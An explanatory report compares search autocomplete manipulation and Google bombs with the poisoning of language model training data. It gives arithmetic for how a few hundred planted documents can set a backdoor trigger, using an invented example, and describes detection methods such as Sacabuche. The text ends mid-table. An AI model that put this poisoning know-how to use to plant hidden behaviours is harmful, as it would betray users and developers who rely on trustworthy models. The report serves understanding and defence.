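# Search autocomplete manipulation and the poisoning of language model training data

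## How search suggestions and language models each learn from the public

Search autocomplete manipulation means sending a search engine large numbers of searches so that it suggests a chosen phrase to other people as they type. Training-data poisoning means planting text where a language model's developers will collect it, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. Promoters have sold autocomplete manipulation as a service for years, and in experiments a few hundred planted documents have been enough to give a model a hidden behaviour. Both attacks work because search engines and language models predict what comes next from records of what people wrote before, and almost anyone can add to those records.

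### How a search engine makes suggestions

A suggestion is a completed query that a search engine offers while the user is still typing. *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, 2020) describes suggestions as guesses at the query a user most likely intends, made primarily from frequent queries in the engine's log of past searches.

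The simplest version of the method goes by the name MostPopularCompletion. As *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) sets it out, the engine takes the stored queries that begin with the typed query and sorts them by past frequency. In the notation of *Seasonality Based Reranking of E-commerce Autocomplete Using Natural Language Queries* (2023), $C(p)$ is the set of stored queries that begin with the typed query $p$, and $f(q)$ is the number of times the query $q$ appears in the log. Dividing each count by the total gives an estimate of the chance that someone who has typed $p$ wants $q$:

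$$\hat{P}(q \mid p) = \frac{f(q)}{\sum_{q' \in C(p)} f(q')}$$

Suggestions based only on past queries can be fairly accurate. Hiemstra (2020), in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, built suggestions from searches that AOL users made in 2006 and tested them on later searches from the same log. After a user had typed one word, the query they went on to make ranked around fourth in the list on average.

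To see how a small number of extra searches affects the ranking of search suggestions, suppose that a fictional firm, Quillmere, wants its name among them and arranges 150 searches for each of two phrases.

| Typed query | Completion | Searches before | Searches after | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eastmarch plumber | eastmarch plumber reviews | 100 | 100 | 28% |
| eastmarch plumber | eastmarch plumber prices | 100 | 100 | 28% |
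| eastmarch plumber | eastmarch plumber quillmere | 5 | 155 | 44% |
| weather | weather tomorrow | 100,000 | 100,000 | 99.8% |
| weather | weather quillmere | 5 | 155 | 0.2% |

The same effort puts Quillmere first for the plumber query but has almost no effect on the weather query. The effort needed depends only on the rival completions of the same typed query, not on the total size of the log, which may run to billions of searches. Hazen and colleagues also say that rare typed queries are easier to manipulate on real search engines because few other queries compete with the planted one.

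Google says its autocomplete systems consider factors including the language of the query, the searcher's location, trending interest and the searcher's past searches. It says some predictions of single words and phrases also draw on word patterns across the web. In an earlier account of the feature, Google gave the example that someone who types "driving test" in California gets different suggestions from someone in Ontario. According to Google's *How Search works with your activity*, someone who has just searched for chocolate cake and then types "how to make" is more likely to get "how to make chocolate frosting".

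Freshness matters most for manipulation. A trending completion can appear above one that is more common over time, and some published methods use a forecast of each query's popularity instead of past counts. Hazen and colleagues note that if an engine counts only searches within a recent window, a short burst can replace an established suggestion until those searches fall outside the window. So 150 searches in one afternoon may have more effect than 150 spread over a year.

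In the last step, Google's automated systems try to block predictions that are, for example, hateful, sexually explicit or dangerous, along with those unlikely to lead to reliable content. Staff remove policy violations that get through, together with close variants. Users can still type the full query for a removed suggestion and get the same results. In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced a redesigned search box with AI-powered suggestions that "go beyond autocomplete".

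### How ranking differs

Once the user submits the query, the search engine ranks web pages using different evidence from what it uses for suggestions. Google says its systems rank an index of hundreds of billions of pages and other items, mostly by scoring each page on many signals. One of the oldest signals is PageRank, which gives a page a higher score when other pages link to it, especially if those pages have high scores themselves. PageRank has changed a lot but is still part of Google's core systems.

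Content accounts for another large share of the score. According to Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, the most basic sign of relevance is that a page contains the words of the query in its headings or text. Links from prominent websites count as a sign of quality. Ease of use, recency, the searcher's location and aggregated data on how people interact with results also affect the score. Their weights vary by query, so recency counts for more in a search about the news than in one for a dictionary definition.

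Raising a page's search ranking therefore requires publishing or changing web content, or obtaining links, while changing a suggestion requires only searching. In *Game of Missuggestions*, a 2018 study of manipulated suggestions, Wang, Mi and colleagues assumed that spreading a large amount of content across many reputable websites takes more resources than faking queries. Language models have since made the content easy to write, but getting it onto reputable websites is still the harder part.

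### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the training text, or corpus, of current models often runs to trillions of tokens. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit collection of copies of billions of web pages.

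Most developers disclose little about their corpora. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for each stage of building its open model family. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 releases of Common Crawl. Curation, the process of turning crawled pages into a corpus, began with programs that extracted the text from each page. They discarded documents that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, repeated themselves heavily or contained no English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion. The team sorted these by topic and estimated quality, favoured the better ones, and added academic papers, computer code and other sources. The final corpus had 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from general web pages. Software makes nearly all the decisions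 about individual documents because there are too many for people to read.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It took over 90% of the computing power used for Olmo 3's base model. The model works through the corpus and adjusts its weights to predict each token from the tokens before it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates the task with "The quick brown fox". If the next word in the document is "jumps", training should make "jumps" the most probable continuation.

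### What a training step does with one document

Call the tokens of a document $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$, and the model's weights $\theta$. At each position $t$ the model assigns some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss for the document is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The word "jumps" adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 9.2 if the model gave it a probability of 0.0001. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the average loss per token, $e^{L/T}$, so a higher value means a worse prediction.

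The training program then calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. This makes the token that came next in the document more probable in that context. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains that the other tokens together lose the same amount of probability, because probabilities must add up to one. The push on the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability it already had, so an unlikely continuation changes the model much more than a likely one.

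The training program adds up the loss over a whole batch of text before it updates the weights, so no document has a step to itself. Ettinger and colleagues used batches of about 4 million tokens for their smaller model and 8 million for their larger one. A document of 1,000 tokens is one four-thousandth of the smaller batch, and at that batch size a single pass through the corpus takes about one and a half million steps. Whether a few planted documents have a noticeable effect depends on what the rest of the corpus contains.

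In a second invented example, the phrase "copper lantern nine" occurs in only 250 documents in the corpus, all planted, and is always followed by "marmalade". If the model gives "marmalade" probability $p$ after this phrase, these documents contribute $-250 \log p$ to the total loss, and that contribution is smallest when $p = 1$. No other document contains the phrase, so none directly pushes $p$ down.

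Now suppose that the planter chooses a sentence that is already common. The corpus contains 100,000 documents in which "Paris" follows "the capital of France is", and the planter adds 250 in which "Lyon" does. If $p$ is the probability of "Lyon", the loss from all of them together is

$$-250 \log p - 100{,}000 \log (1-p),$$

and it is smallest at $p = 250 / 100{,}250$, or about 0.25%. The planted documents have shifted the prediction by a quarter of one percentage point.

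Language model training uses the same calculation as the plumber and weather examples. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) formally describes how training aims to match the model's predictions to the frequencies in the corpus. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls these frequencies the empirical next-token distribution. For a given phrase, each frequency is the count of one continuation divided by the count of all continuations, just like the estimate behind a search suggestion, so adding a billion documents on other subjects would change neither result.

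The comparison is limited because a search engine can look up its counts, while a language model has no table of phrases and stores everything it learns in one set of weights. What it learned from other text therefore affects how it treats "copper lantern nine", and 250 occurrences in a single pass may leave $p$ well short of 1. The arithmetic gives the value that training pushes $p$ towards, but experiments are needed to find how many documents it takes to get close.

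### From a pretrained model to an answer

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and post-training turns it into a useful assistant. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues first trained the model on examples of good responses. They then used pairs of better and worse answers to teach it which to prefer, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that score well, for instance by correctly solving a mathematical problem. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the text used in this post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining corpus. Developers choose or generate this material, so a stranger's web page is less likely to end up in it.

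Many products add retrieval to a language model. When a user asks a question, the product runs a search and places text from some of the pages it finds in the model's input, next to the question. The pages don't change the model's weights, and they affect only the answers for which the product fetches them. AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, had more than a billion monthly users by May 2026. That month, Google also announced agents that monitor blogs, news sites and social posts on a user's behalf.

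Outsiders can influence what the public reads in three ways. Anyone who can submit searches can add to the query log and change which questions people are prompted to ask. Anyone who can publish a page and get it to rank well enough for a product to retrieve it can influence a model's answers, so manipulating search rankings can now also manipulate those answers. Anyone whose text is collected by a crawler and kept during curation can add to the training corpus. That text changes the model's weights, so it can affect answers long after the original page is gone.

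### Terms for poisoning

A poisoned document is one that someone has written or altered to change the behavior of a model trained on it. Inclusion probability is the chance that a poisoned document planted on a web page ends up in the training corpus. The Olmo 3 corpus drew on 3.15 billion general web documents, a little over 1% of the number originally crawled. That percentage reflects the removal of huge numbers of duplicates, so it is a poor guide to any particular page's chance of inclusion.

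The poison count is the number of poisoned documents or tokens in a corpus, and the poison rate is their share of it. If 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each entered a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the poison rate would be about four tokens in every hundred million. In a corpus ten times larger, the count would still be 250 but the rate would be a tenth as high.

Some poisoning is meant to create a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. (Wang and colleagues use "trigger" for what a person types into a search box, which this report calls the typed query.) If the trigger were "copper lantern nine", the model could behave normally for everyone who never typed those words. Other poisoning has no trigger and is meant to change how the model answers ordinary questions. The planted text then has to compete with everything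 else in the corpus on the same subject, as "Lyon" did with "Paris". Each time developers enlarge their corpora, an attacker has to plant more text if success depends on the poison rate, but not if it depends on the poison count.

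## How suggestions and rankings have been manipulated

Businesses can pay to have their names added to a search engine's suggestions. In 2017, Wang and colleagues contacted companies that sell this service, bought a campaign from one of them, and searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for suggestions that looked like the companies' work. Others have run campaigns more openly. Search marketers have written up their own experiments, and bloggers have recruited one another in public to push a page up Google's results.

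### How the trade works

A client tells the manipulation provider which typed query to target, which suggestion should appear under it and how long the campaign should last. The provider's main task is to get searches for the full suggested phrase into the query log. Some providers hire people to search by hand, and can choose workers in a particular area if the client wants the suggestion to appear there.

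Some manipulators use software to run the searches. Seopmb, a Chinese tool, runs them in its users' browsers. Users spend points to have their phrases searched for, and can earn points by letting the tool search for other people's. iXiala, another Chinese service, covers 19 search and shopping platforms and supplies code that clients add to their websites. When someone visits, the code fetches phrases from iXiala and submits them to search engines from the visitor's browser. Wang and colleagues found about 10,000 websites with such code.

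Some campaigns also plant web pages that contain the phrase they are promoting. Wang and colleagues think this may help because the ranking of such pages could affect the order of suggestions. They found promoted phrases on 2,928 hacked websites, including virginia.edu, and on 120,000 spam pages on free hosting services. The hacked websites were connected with 5.6% of the manipulated suggestions and the spam pages with 9%, so most campaigns apparently used neither.

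The campaign succeeds when an ordinary user picks the suggestion. In May 2017, Google suggested "strongvault online backup free download" to people who typed "online backup free download". Strongvault was a program that installed adware and hijacked the browser. Its name did not appear in the first 100 results for the typed query, but a site promoting it ranked highly for the longer phrase. The suggestion moved people to a search where Strongvault had hardly any competitors, so the client didn't have to outrank well-known backup companies.

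Wang and colleagues obtained prices from five providers:

| Provider | Where it works | Price | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affordable Reputation Management (US) | Google, Bing, Yahoo, Amazon and others | $370 a month | 1–3 months |
| Search Reputation (US) | Google, Bing, Yahoo | $1,200 a month | 3 months |
| Google Autocomplete Changer (US) | Google, Bing, Yahoo | $2,500 fixed | 3 months |
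| Seopmb (China) | Baidu, Sogou, 360 | $1–20 a day | 1 month |
| iXiala (China) | Baidu, Sogou, 360, Taobao and others | $2–12 a day | 3–15 days |

Wang and colleagues estimated from their contact with iXiala that the company took in $569,000 a week from 465,000 suggestions, with $54,000 of that going to the people who ran the campaigns. They call the revenue figure anecdotal. It works out to about $1.22 per suggestion per week, less than the lowest price the company quoted for a single day. Most clients may have paid far less than the list price, or many of the suggestions may not have been in paid campaigns that week.

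They also estimated what a manipulated suggestion earns for the buyer. A commercial keyword tool had search volumes for 189,808 of the suggestions they had identified, and the average was 584 searches a month. They assumed that 71.3% of searchers click on a result and that a click is worth $0.23, the average price of an advertising click on these keywords:

$$584 \times 0.713 \times \$0.23 \approx \$95 \text{ a month}$$

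This overstates the benefit to the buyer in one respect, since it counts a click on any result as a click on the buyer's site. Even so, $95 a month would not cover the $370 that the cheapest American provider charged. The purchase makes more sense for a lender or a law firm, which may earn hundreds of dollars from one new customer, or for a buyer paying the lower Chinese prices.

### How common manipulated suggestions were

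Wang and colleagues measured the trade from outside by collecting the suggestions for a million popular keywords, 386 gambling terms and 514 names of drugs and related terms. They then typed those suggestions in as new queries and repeated the process for two or three rounds. They did this every day from 9 February to 9 May 2017 and collected 114 million query-suggestion pairs. Their software, which looked for mismatches in meaning and unusual search results, classified about 383,000 suggestions as manipulated. These made up 0.48% of Google's suggestions, 0.37% of Bing's and 0.2% of Yahoo's.

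On Google, the software judged 324,610 of 67 million suggestions to be manipulated. Because each typed query brings up several suggestions, the share of queries affected was higher. On an average day, 1.9% of typed queries had at least one flagged suggestion. About a sixth of the flagged suggestions on Google were among the top three in their list.

Manipulated suggestions appeared for about 4% of typed queries about loans, a higher share than for any other subject. Google did not accept advertisements for payday loans, but 536 typed queries about them brought up suggestions such as "online payday loans get cash now - cashnow.com". Wang and colleagues classed at least a fifth of all cases of manipulation as underground advertising, such as for gambling or malware. In one campaign, 245 suggestions led to 1,672 websites, most of which sent visitors on to malicious downloads.

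Manipulated suggestions lasted 34 days on average, compared with 63 days for legitimate ones, and 39.3% of the manipulated ones stayed on Google for more than 30 days. The true averages are probably longer, especially for legitimate suggestions, because the study lasted three months and could not record longer lifetimes.

These figures depend on how well Wang and colleagues could recognise manipulation, because they had no independent record of which suggestions someone had planted. They began with 150 examples that manipulation companies had posted online to advertise their services, and 300 suggestions that they judged legitimate. The planted examples tended to name a specific, little-known product with only a loose connection to the typed query. The software then looked for the same traits in the rest of the collection.

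The researchers checked 1,000 pairs by hand and agreed with 95.4% of the cases the software judged to be manipulated. But they looked for much the same traits as the software did, counting a suggestion as manipulated if it promoted something too obscure to stand out in the results for the typed query and clashed with what the user seemed to want. A small company whose own customers often search for its name could fit that description without having paid anyone to promote it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are hard to verify, and estimate that 95% of them combined an unpopular product with words from the typed query.

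The true rate could therefore be lower than 0.48%, but it could also be higher, because the software would tend to miss campaigns for products that are well known or closely related to the typed query. The figure also does not describe the suggestions that an average person sees. The million keywords came from a list of terms that advertisers pay high prices for, and Wang and colleagues added the gambling and drug terms because manipulators were known to target them.

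### A campaign bought as a test

The purchase provides firmer evidence because the researchers knew that someone had planted the suggestion. They chose Affordable Reputation Management, which hired workers around the United States to search for the target phrase on Google, click on the client's website in the results and then click on another link within that website. Wang and colleagues had set up the website, and it recorded every visitor who arrived from Google.

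The website recorded visits from 102 hosts (internet-connected devices) in 78 locations, with an average of 5.4 visits a day. Within a month, the phrase was the first suggestion.

At 5.4 visits a day, the website received about 160 visits over 30 days, or between one and two per device. There may have been more searches than visits, since the website could not record workers who searched but did not click through. Wang and colleagues also assumed, but could not check, that most of the visitors worked for the provider.

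Manipulated suggestions with a known search volume averaged 584 searches a month, more than three times the number of visits recorded in the test. Searches and visits are different measures, and the 584 may include both planted searches and searches by people who clicked on the suggestion. Even so, about a hundred people, each searching once or twice, may be enough to put a phrase at the top of Google's suggestions.

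That conclusion is based on one phrase. Wang and colleagues did not publish the phrase or say how many searches the rival suggestions had, and they did not track a similar phrase that nobody was promoting. A phrase that nobody else searches for would be unlikely to reach first place by chance, but the test doesn't show how much harder it would have been to promote a phrase with more competition.

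### Why rare phrases are cheap

The number of searches a manipulator needs depends on how popular the rival completions are, as with the plumber and weather queries in the previous section. Suppose $N$ people a month type the start of a query and then complete it, and a share $s$ of them use the most popular completion. If the search engine ranks completions by search counts alone, the manipulator needs slightly more than $sN$ searches a month to reach first place.

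If $s$ is 40%, 121 searches are enough when $N$ is 300, but the manipulator needs more than 400,000 when $N$ is a million. The provider's price of $370 for about 160 recorded visits is roughly $2.30 a visit. If the price rose in proportion to the number of searches, the first campaign would cost about $280 a month and the second more than $900,000.

Few people see a suggestion that appears only under a rare phrase, so manipulators can promote the same suggestion under many typed queries. Wang and colleagues found that 20% of manipulated suggestions appeared under more than one query, and that a suggestion for the web hosting company Doteasy appeared under 123. People who type long, specific queries are also more likely to buy. One suggestion in the study was "phoenix divorce attorney sampair", and someone who has typed the first three words is probably looking for a lawyer in Phoenix. A law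 firm may gain more from reaching a few hundred such people than from reaching a million who aren't looking for a lawyer.

Once the suggestion is visible, real users also reinforce it. Hiemstra points out that people select suggestions because they are shown, sometimes out of confusion or surprise, and that each selection adds a search to the query log. A manipulator may therefore need fewer planted searches to keep a suggestion in place than to get it there.

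### Experiments with paid and volunteer searchers

Search marketers had been testing the method for years before Wang and colleagues bought their campaign. One of the best known, Brent Payne, hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to search for particular phrases. According to Search Engine Land's *How Google Instant’s Autocomplete Suggestions Work*, those phrases appeared as suggestions until Google removed them. Wiideman's *Google Autocomplete*, a 2010 study of the feature, adds that Payne used hundreds of workers and chose phrases that hardly anyone searched for and few web pages matched.

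In *How Google’s "Search Suggest" (Instant) Works*, the search marketer Rand Fishkin, posting as randfish (2012), described asking about 1,000 volunteers around the world to search for "travel blog Everywhereist". Everywhereist is a blog by Fishkin's wife. The phrase soon appeared among Google's suggestions in places where many of Fishkin's followers lived. Fishkin had mainly wanted to know whether the searches would also raise the blog's ranking. They did not seem to, which is unsurprising because the volunteers hadn't created any new pages or links.

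In a larger experiment, Dan Petrovic, who runs an Australian search marketing company, had 1,500 Mechanical Turk workers search for a commercially valuable term, search again with a brand name added, and then click on the brand's website. Clicks on the website rose, but neither the suggestions nor the rankings changed.

There may not have been enough searches in any one place, since suggestions depend on location. On a typical day, 283 of Petrovic's 515 clicks came from India and 147 from the United States, with the rest spread over more than 20 other countries. A valuable commercial term also has popular rival completions, and Google may have discounted the workers' searches. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Petrovic thought a longer test with more workers might have had a different result. But the number of searches alone is a poor guide to success, since 1,500 workers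 failed with a competitive term, while about a hundred devices were enough for the phrase Wang and colleagues chose.

Companies also use the method to hide suggestions that embarrass them. Because a search engine shows only a few suggestions at a time, promoting harmless ones can push a damaging one off the list. Kayser-Bril (2020) reported in *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* that some companies did this by paying Mechanical Turk workers small sums to search for chosen terms. In Search Engine Land's *How Google Autocomplete Can Affect Your Brand’s SEO & ORM Strategy*, a reputation management firm described collecting Google's suggestions for hundreds of companies to find words that Google already tended to suggest after a company's name, so that it could promote the same words for its clients. The firm sells this service and did not disclose its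 methods, so the article is better evidence that the service exists than that it works.

Pranksters have also used mass searching to manipulate Google's public list of fast-rising searches, a separate feature from autocomplete. One morning in June 2010, phrases such as "fried chicken" and "comic book stores" filled the list, and then a racial slur reached first place. The Next Web's *Ok, Who Hacked Google Trends This Time?* (2010) treated it as a possible hack. Cha's *Spinning a new web*, a profile of the message board 4chan, attributed it to a prank that sent large numbers of people to search for the same words at the same time. Autocomplete manipulation works in a similar way, since both features draw on what people search for and respond to sudden bursts of interest.

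### Google bombs

Campaigns to manipulate search rankings have used links instead of searches. Google treats the clickable words of a link, known as anchor text, as a description of the page the link leads to. If enough websites use the words "miserable failure" as the anchor text for links to a page, that page can rank first for the phrase even if it doesn't contain it. Google's own account, *A quick word about Googlebombs* (Moulton and Carattini, 2007), defines a Google bomb as a prank that tries to make someone else's site rank for an obscure or meaningless query.

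The "miserable failure" campaign began in late October 2003. George Johnston, a computer programmer who wrote a left-leaning blog, wanted searches for the phrase to lead to George W. Bush's official biography on the White House website. Richard Gephardt, a Democratic candidate for president, had been using the phrase to describe Bush's record. Johnston told the New York Times, in *Engineering Google Results to Make a Political Point* (2004), that it took about six weeks to make the biography Google's first result. The page also came first on Yahoo and second on MSN Search.

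Johnston didn't know how many links this had taken, but said a handful of blogs had played a major part. ClickZ's *Google's (and Inktomi's) Miserable Failure* put the number at a few hundred at most, which is roughly consistent with later evidence. Tatum's *Deconstructing Google bombs* (2005) found 2,690 pages that linked to the biography, or about 1,000 after removing repeats from the same website. Of these, 43% were government websites with ordinary reasons for linking, and another 43% (about 430) were blogs and personal websites, most of which were taking part in the campaign. Tatum counted them after the biography had reached first place, so a smaller number may have been enough to get it there.

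Some Google bombs may have needed as few as 20 links, according to the New York Times. The popularity of the linking websites and the obscurity of the phrase mattered more than the number of sites. Craig Silverstein, then Google's director of technology, told the newspaper that the company saw the problem only with obscure queries and that a query such as "IBM" would probably be impossible to manipulate this way. Moulton and Carattini also attributed the pranks' success to the lack of relevant pages competing for the phrase. In July 2005, Tatum asked a class of undergraduates to try a Google bomb, and they got a library project's website to first place for "issues that matter".

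Opponents can manipulate the results for a rare phrase just as easily. Conservative bloggers responded to Johnston's campaign by linking "miserable failure" to Michael Moore, Jimmy Carter and Hillary Clinton, and by January 2004 Bush's biography had serious competition for first place. ClickZ pointed out that the campaign also harmed people searching for the phrase's origin, because it pushed pages such as Gephardt's campaign website further down the results.

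Links can affect rankings for years because they remain until someone changes or deletes the pages they are on. The White House moved Bush's biography to a new address in September 2006. According to Search Engine Land's *Bush*, it also redirected the old address to a general page about the current president, so the old links counted towards that page. Barack Obama inherited those links when he took office. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush administration hands off ‘failure’ Google bombs to Obama* (2009) reported that Obama's biography was the first result on Google for "failure" and the second on Yahoo for "miserable failure", more than five years after Johnston started the campaign.

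By January 2007, Moulton and Carattini knew of fewer than a hundred well-known Google bombs. Most were jokes or insults, but Zeller (2006), in *Gaming the Search Engine, in a Political Season*, described left-leaning web users who tried to make unflattering news articles about Republican candidates more prominent in search results. Fortune (2018) still used the term "Google bombing" when searches for "idiot" brought up Donald Trump.

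### Telling campaigns from ordinary behaviour

The best evidence that someone planted a suggestion or a ranking comes from the people who did it. Johnston, Payne and Fishkin all described their own campaigns, and Wang and colleagues paid for theirs. An offensive or false suggestion is much weaker evidence, because ordinary users also search for offensive and false things.

Kayser-Bril, writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch, tested four search engines with unfinished queries about seven individuals and five groups of people, such as "the French are". The 1,117 queries produced 5,365 suggestions. On average, each query produced almost one slanderous or demeaning suggestion, and every two queries produced one false statement. The test did not look at who made the searches behind these suggestions, so it cannot show whether any were planted.

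Hiemstra argues that many harmful suggestions come from people who want to check a rumour or expose it. Bettina Wulff, Germany's former first lady, sued Google because it completed her name with words such as "escort". A false rumour can produce such suggestions without any organiser if it makes thousands of people curious. Hiemstra also shows suggestions about George Floyd from June 2020, soon after a police officer killed him in Minneapolis. Floyd had become a target of disinformation, but Hiemstra says it is hard to prove that anyone deliberately manipulated the suggestions.

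Some odd suggestions have had more ordinary causes. In late 2009, "climategate", the name for a controversy over climate scientists' emails, appeared among Google's suggestions and soon vanished, and some people assumed that Google had removed it by hand. Google told Search Engine Land that a feature for showing sudden spikes in interest had dropped the word when its popularity didn't last. A skydiving company complained that its name brought up "death" and "accident", but one of its customers had died in a jump.

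It can be just as difficult to tell whether people acted together. In 1999, Microsoft's home page became the first result for "more evil than Satan himself". Google said at the time that many critics had made the comparison independently, but the New York Times considered that unlikely given later Google bombs. In 2008, a swastika reached the top of Google's list of rising searches. The Los Angeles Times' *Rise and fall of the Googled swastika* reported Google's theory that the searches came from a popular message board, where many members wanted to know what the symbol was. If so, one post could have prompted thousands of searches by people who weren't trying to manipulate anything.

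Steve Lerner, a student in Toronto, caused a Google bomb by accident. In 2003 he posted a parody of a Google results page on his blog. The page showed no results for "French military victories" and suggested "French military defeats" instead. Other bloggers linked to it because they found it funny, and it became Google's first result for "French military victories".

In March 2004, an antisemitic website was the first result on Google for the word "Jew". Tatum found no sign that other websites had helped raise its ranking, and attributed its position to the links among its own pages. Daniel Sieradski, who edited a website about Jewish culture, then asked bloggers to link the word to its Wikipedia article. Within about a month, the article ranked first. Tatum later counted 2,160 links to it, 87% of them from blogs, although Google listed more than four million results for the word.

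## How search engines defended suggestions and rankings

A search engine company has better evidence of manipulation than any outsider. Its query log can show which searches came from the same user, and its index shows which websites link to one another. The companies publish little about how they use this evidence. Bing's *Web Spam Filtering* (2014) leaves out specifics because spammers would benefit from them, and Hazen and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, give the same reason for secrecy about suggestion filters. Most public knowledge of the defences comes from policy pages, a few posts by employees and academic attempts to build detectors.

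### Counting people instead of searches

The simplest defence is to rank completions by how many different people searched for them. In *A deeper look at autosuggest*, Gulli (2013) wrote that Bing ranked suggestions using the number of users who had submitted a query, how fresh it was, how often people had selected it as a suggestion, and several hundred other signals.

If an engine counts people rather than searches, 150 searches from one computer have no more effect than one. A rate limit similarly caps the searches that an engine accepts or counts from one source in a given period. Google bans automated searches made without its permission, but its policy gives no threshold for action. Location also provides some protection, since a burst of searches in one city may have little effect on suggestions elsewhere.

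These measures can stop one person with a script but are much weaker against a hired crowd. In the campaign that Wang and colleagues bought, counting each device once would have reduced visits by only about a third, and the devices were widely spread. The provider told the researchers its work was hard to detect because real people made the searches. Every new visitor to a website that carried iXiala's code also supplied another real device.

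An engine could wait longer before suggesting a new query, but then its suggestions would lag behind the news. In 2013, Bing took only 5 to 15 minutes to add a suddenly popular query to its store of possible suggestions. Hazen and colleagues say that a rapid change in searches about a person can alert moderators to possible trolling. But when they charted searches about two divisive Americans, the politician Maxine Waters and the television host Tucker Carlson, insulting queries also rose after unfavourable news. A spike is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that anyone organised the searches.

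### Finding promoters in the query log

People paid to promote one phrase often promote others. Liu and colleagues (2016) used this habit in *Detecting Promotion Campaigns in Query Auto Completion* to find campaigns in the logs of a commercial search engine. They built a graph linking each user to the queries that user had made. Their method then spread suspicion from promotional queries to the users who made them, and from those users to their other queries.

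In a simplified example, an engine has confirmed several planted phrases, including "eastmarch plumber quillmere". Each of 100 workers has made ten searches, four of them for confirmed plants, so each worker gets a suspicion score of 0.4. Fifty of them have also searched for "harbour dentist oldfen", and hardly anyone else has. The average score of the people who searched for that phrase is therefore close to 0.4, so the engine treats it as suspicious. All 100 workers also searched for "weather tomorrow", but so did 100,000 ordinary users with scores of zero, so the average for that query is only about 0.0004. The engine can then add the dentist query to its list, recalculate the workers' scores and repeat the process.

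Liu and colleagues extended the method to identify what each campaign was promoting. Some of the same researchers had already tested a detector for promotion campaigns on more than six million entries from a Chinese question-and-answer site, where it outperformed several existing methods (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2015, *Detecting Promotion Campaigns in Community Question Answering*).

Wang and colleagues point out that the graph depends on a company's private logs, thousands of hand-labelled queries and a way to recognise a promoter across searches, such as a cookie. Search engines can't easily share their logs, because the logs reveal what individuals have searched for.

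Promoters can weaken the method by changing their identifiers. If each of the 100 workers appeared to be a new user for every search, the plumber and dentist queries would have no users in common, and suspicion could not spread between them. *Signed Latent Factors for Spamming Activity Detection* (2022) makes the broader criticism that detectors built on noticeable clues tend to handle only one type of spam. It proposes learning separate hidden traits of normal and spam accounts from the whole network of connections.

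### Checking whether a suggestion fits

Wang and colleagues had no query log, so they looked for suggestions whose meaning did not fit the typed query. Their system, Sacabuche, first examines the words of the query and the suggestion. It then runs searches for the suspicious pairs and examines the results. The second step is much slower, so the first has to remove nearly all the legitimate suggestions.

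The software begins by discarding numbers, place names and very common words, and reducing the rest to their basic forms, so that "companies" becomes "company". It then uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. Sacabuche calculates the similarity of two words $a$ and $b$ as

$$S(a,b) = \left(\frac{1+\cos(a,b)}{2}\right)^5$$

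where $\cos(a,b)$ measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction and is 1 if they match exactly. The fifth power makes the score fall quickly as words become less alike. A cosine of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.24, and a cosine of 0 gives 0.03.

A parser finds grammatically linked pairs of words within the typed query and within the suggestion. The software compares these pairs by multiplying the similarities of their words, then combines the results into one score for the suggestion. In the labelled examples, legitimate suggestions averaged 0.67 and manipulated ones 0.56.

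That gap is too small to be reliable. "Strongvault online backup free download" contains every word of the typed query "online backup free download", so its overall score is high. The first step therefore also finds the suggested word that is furthest in meaning from the typed words, here "strongvault", and measures how rare the words are. These measures are combined by a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It reduced 114 million pairs to about 1 million.

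Promoters often plant obscure names, which makes it hard to obtain suitable word embeddings. A standard model trained on news articles covered only 8.89% of the different words in the collection. Wang and colleagues trained their own model on Wikipedia articles in nine languages and raised the coverage to 36.15%. More than half of the words still missing were web addresses, and the rest were rare terms. All the missing words together made up only 0.55% of the text.

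The first step also flagged "norton online backup free download", a legitimate suggestion, because Norton is a specific product. The second step cleared it. Sacabuche searched for the typed query and for the full suggestion and compared the top 20 results of each. Norton appeared often in the results for the typed query, while Strongvault did not. To compare the websites in two lists, the software used a measure called rank-biased overlap:

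$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

Here $A_d$ is the share of websites that the lists have in common in their first $d$ places, and Wang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.9. A shared website near the top counts for more because it raises $A_d$ from a smaller $d$ onward. The average overlap was 0.33 for legitimate suggestions and 0.08 for manipulated ones.

Wang and colleagues gave each of the seven measures an F-score for how well it separated the labelled examples by itself:

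| What Sacabuche measures | Step | F-score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the suggested words become more prominent in result titles | Second | 0.808 |
| Overlap between the websites in the two sets of results | Second | 0.782 |
| Change in the number of results | Second | 0.745 |
| Suggested word furthest in meaning from the typed query | First | 0.741 |
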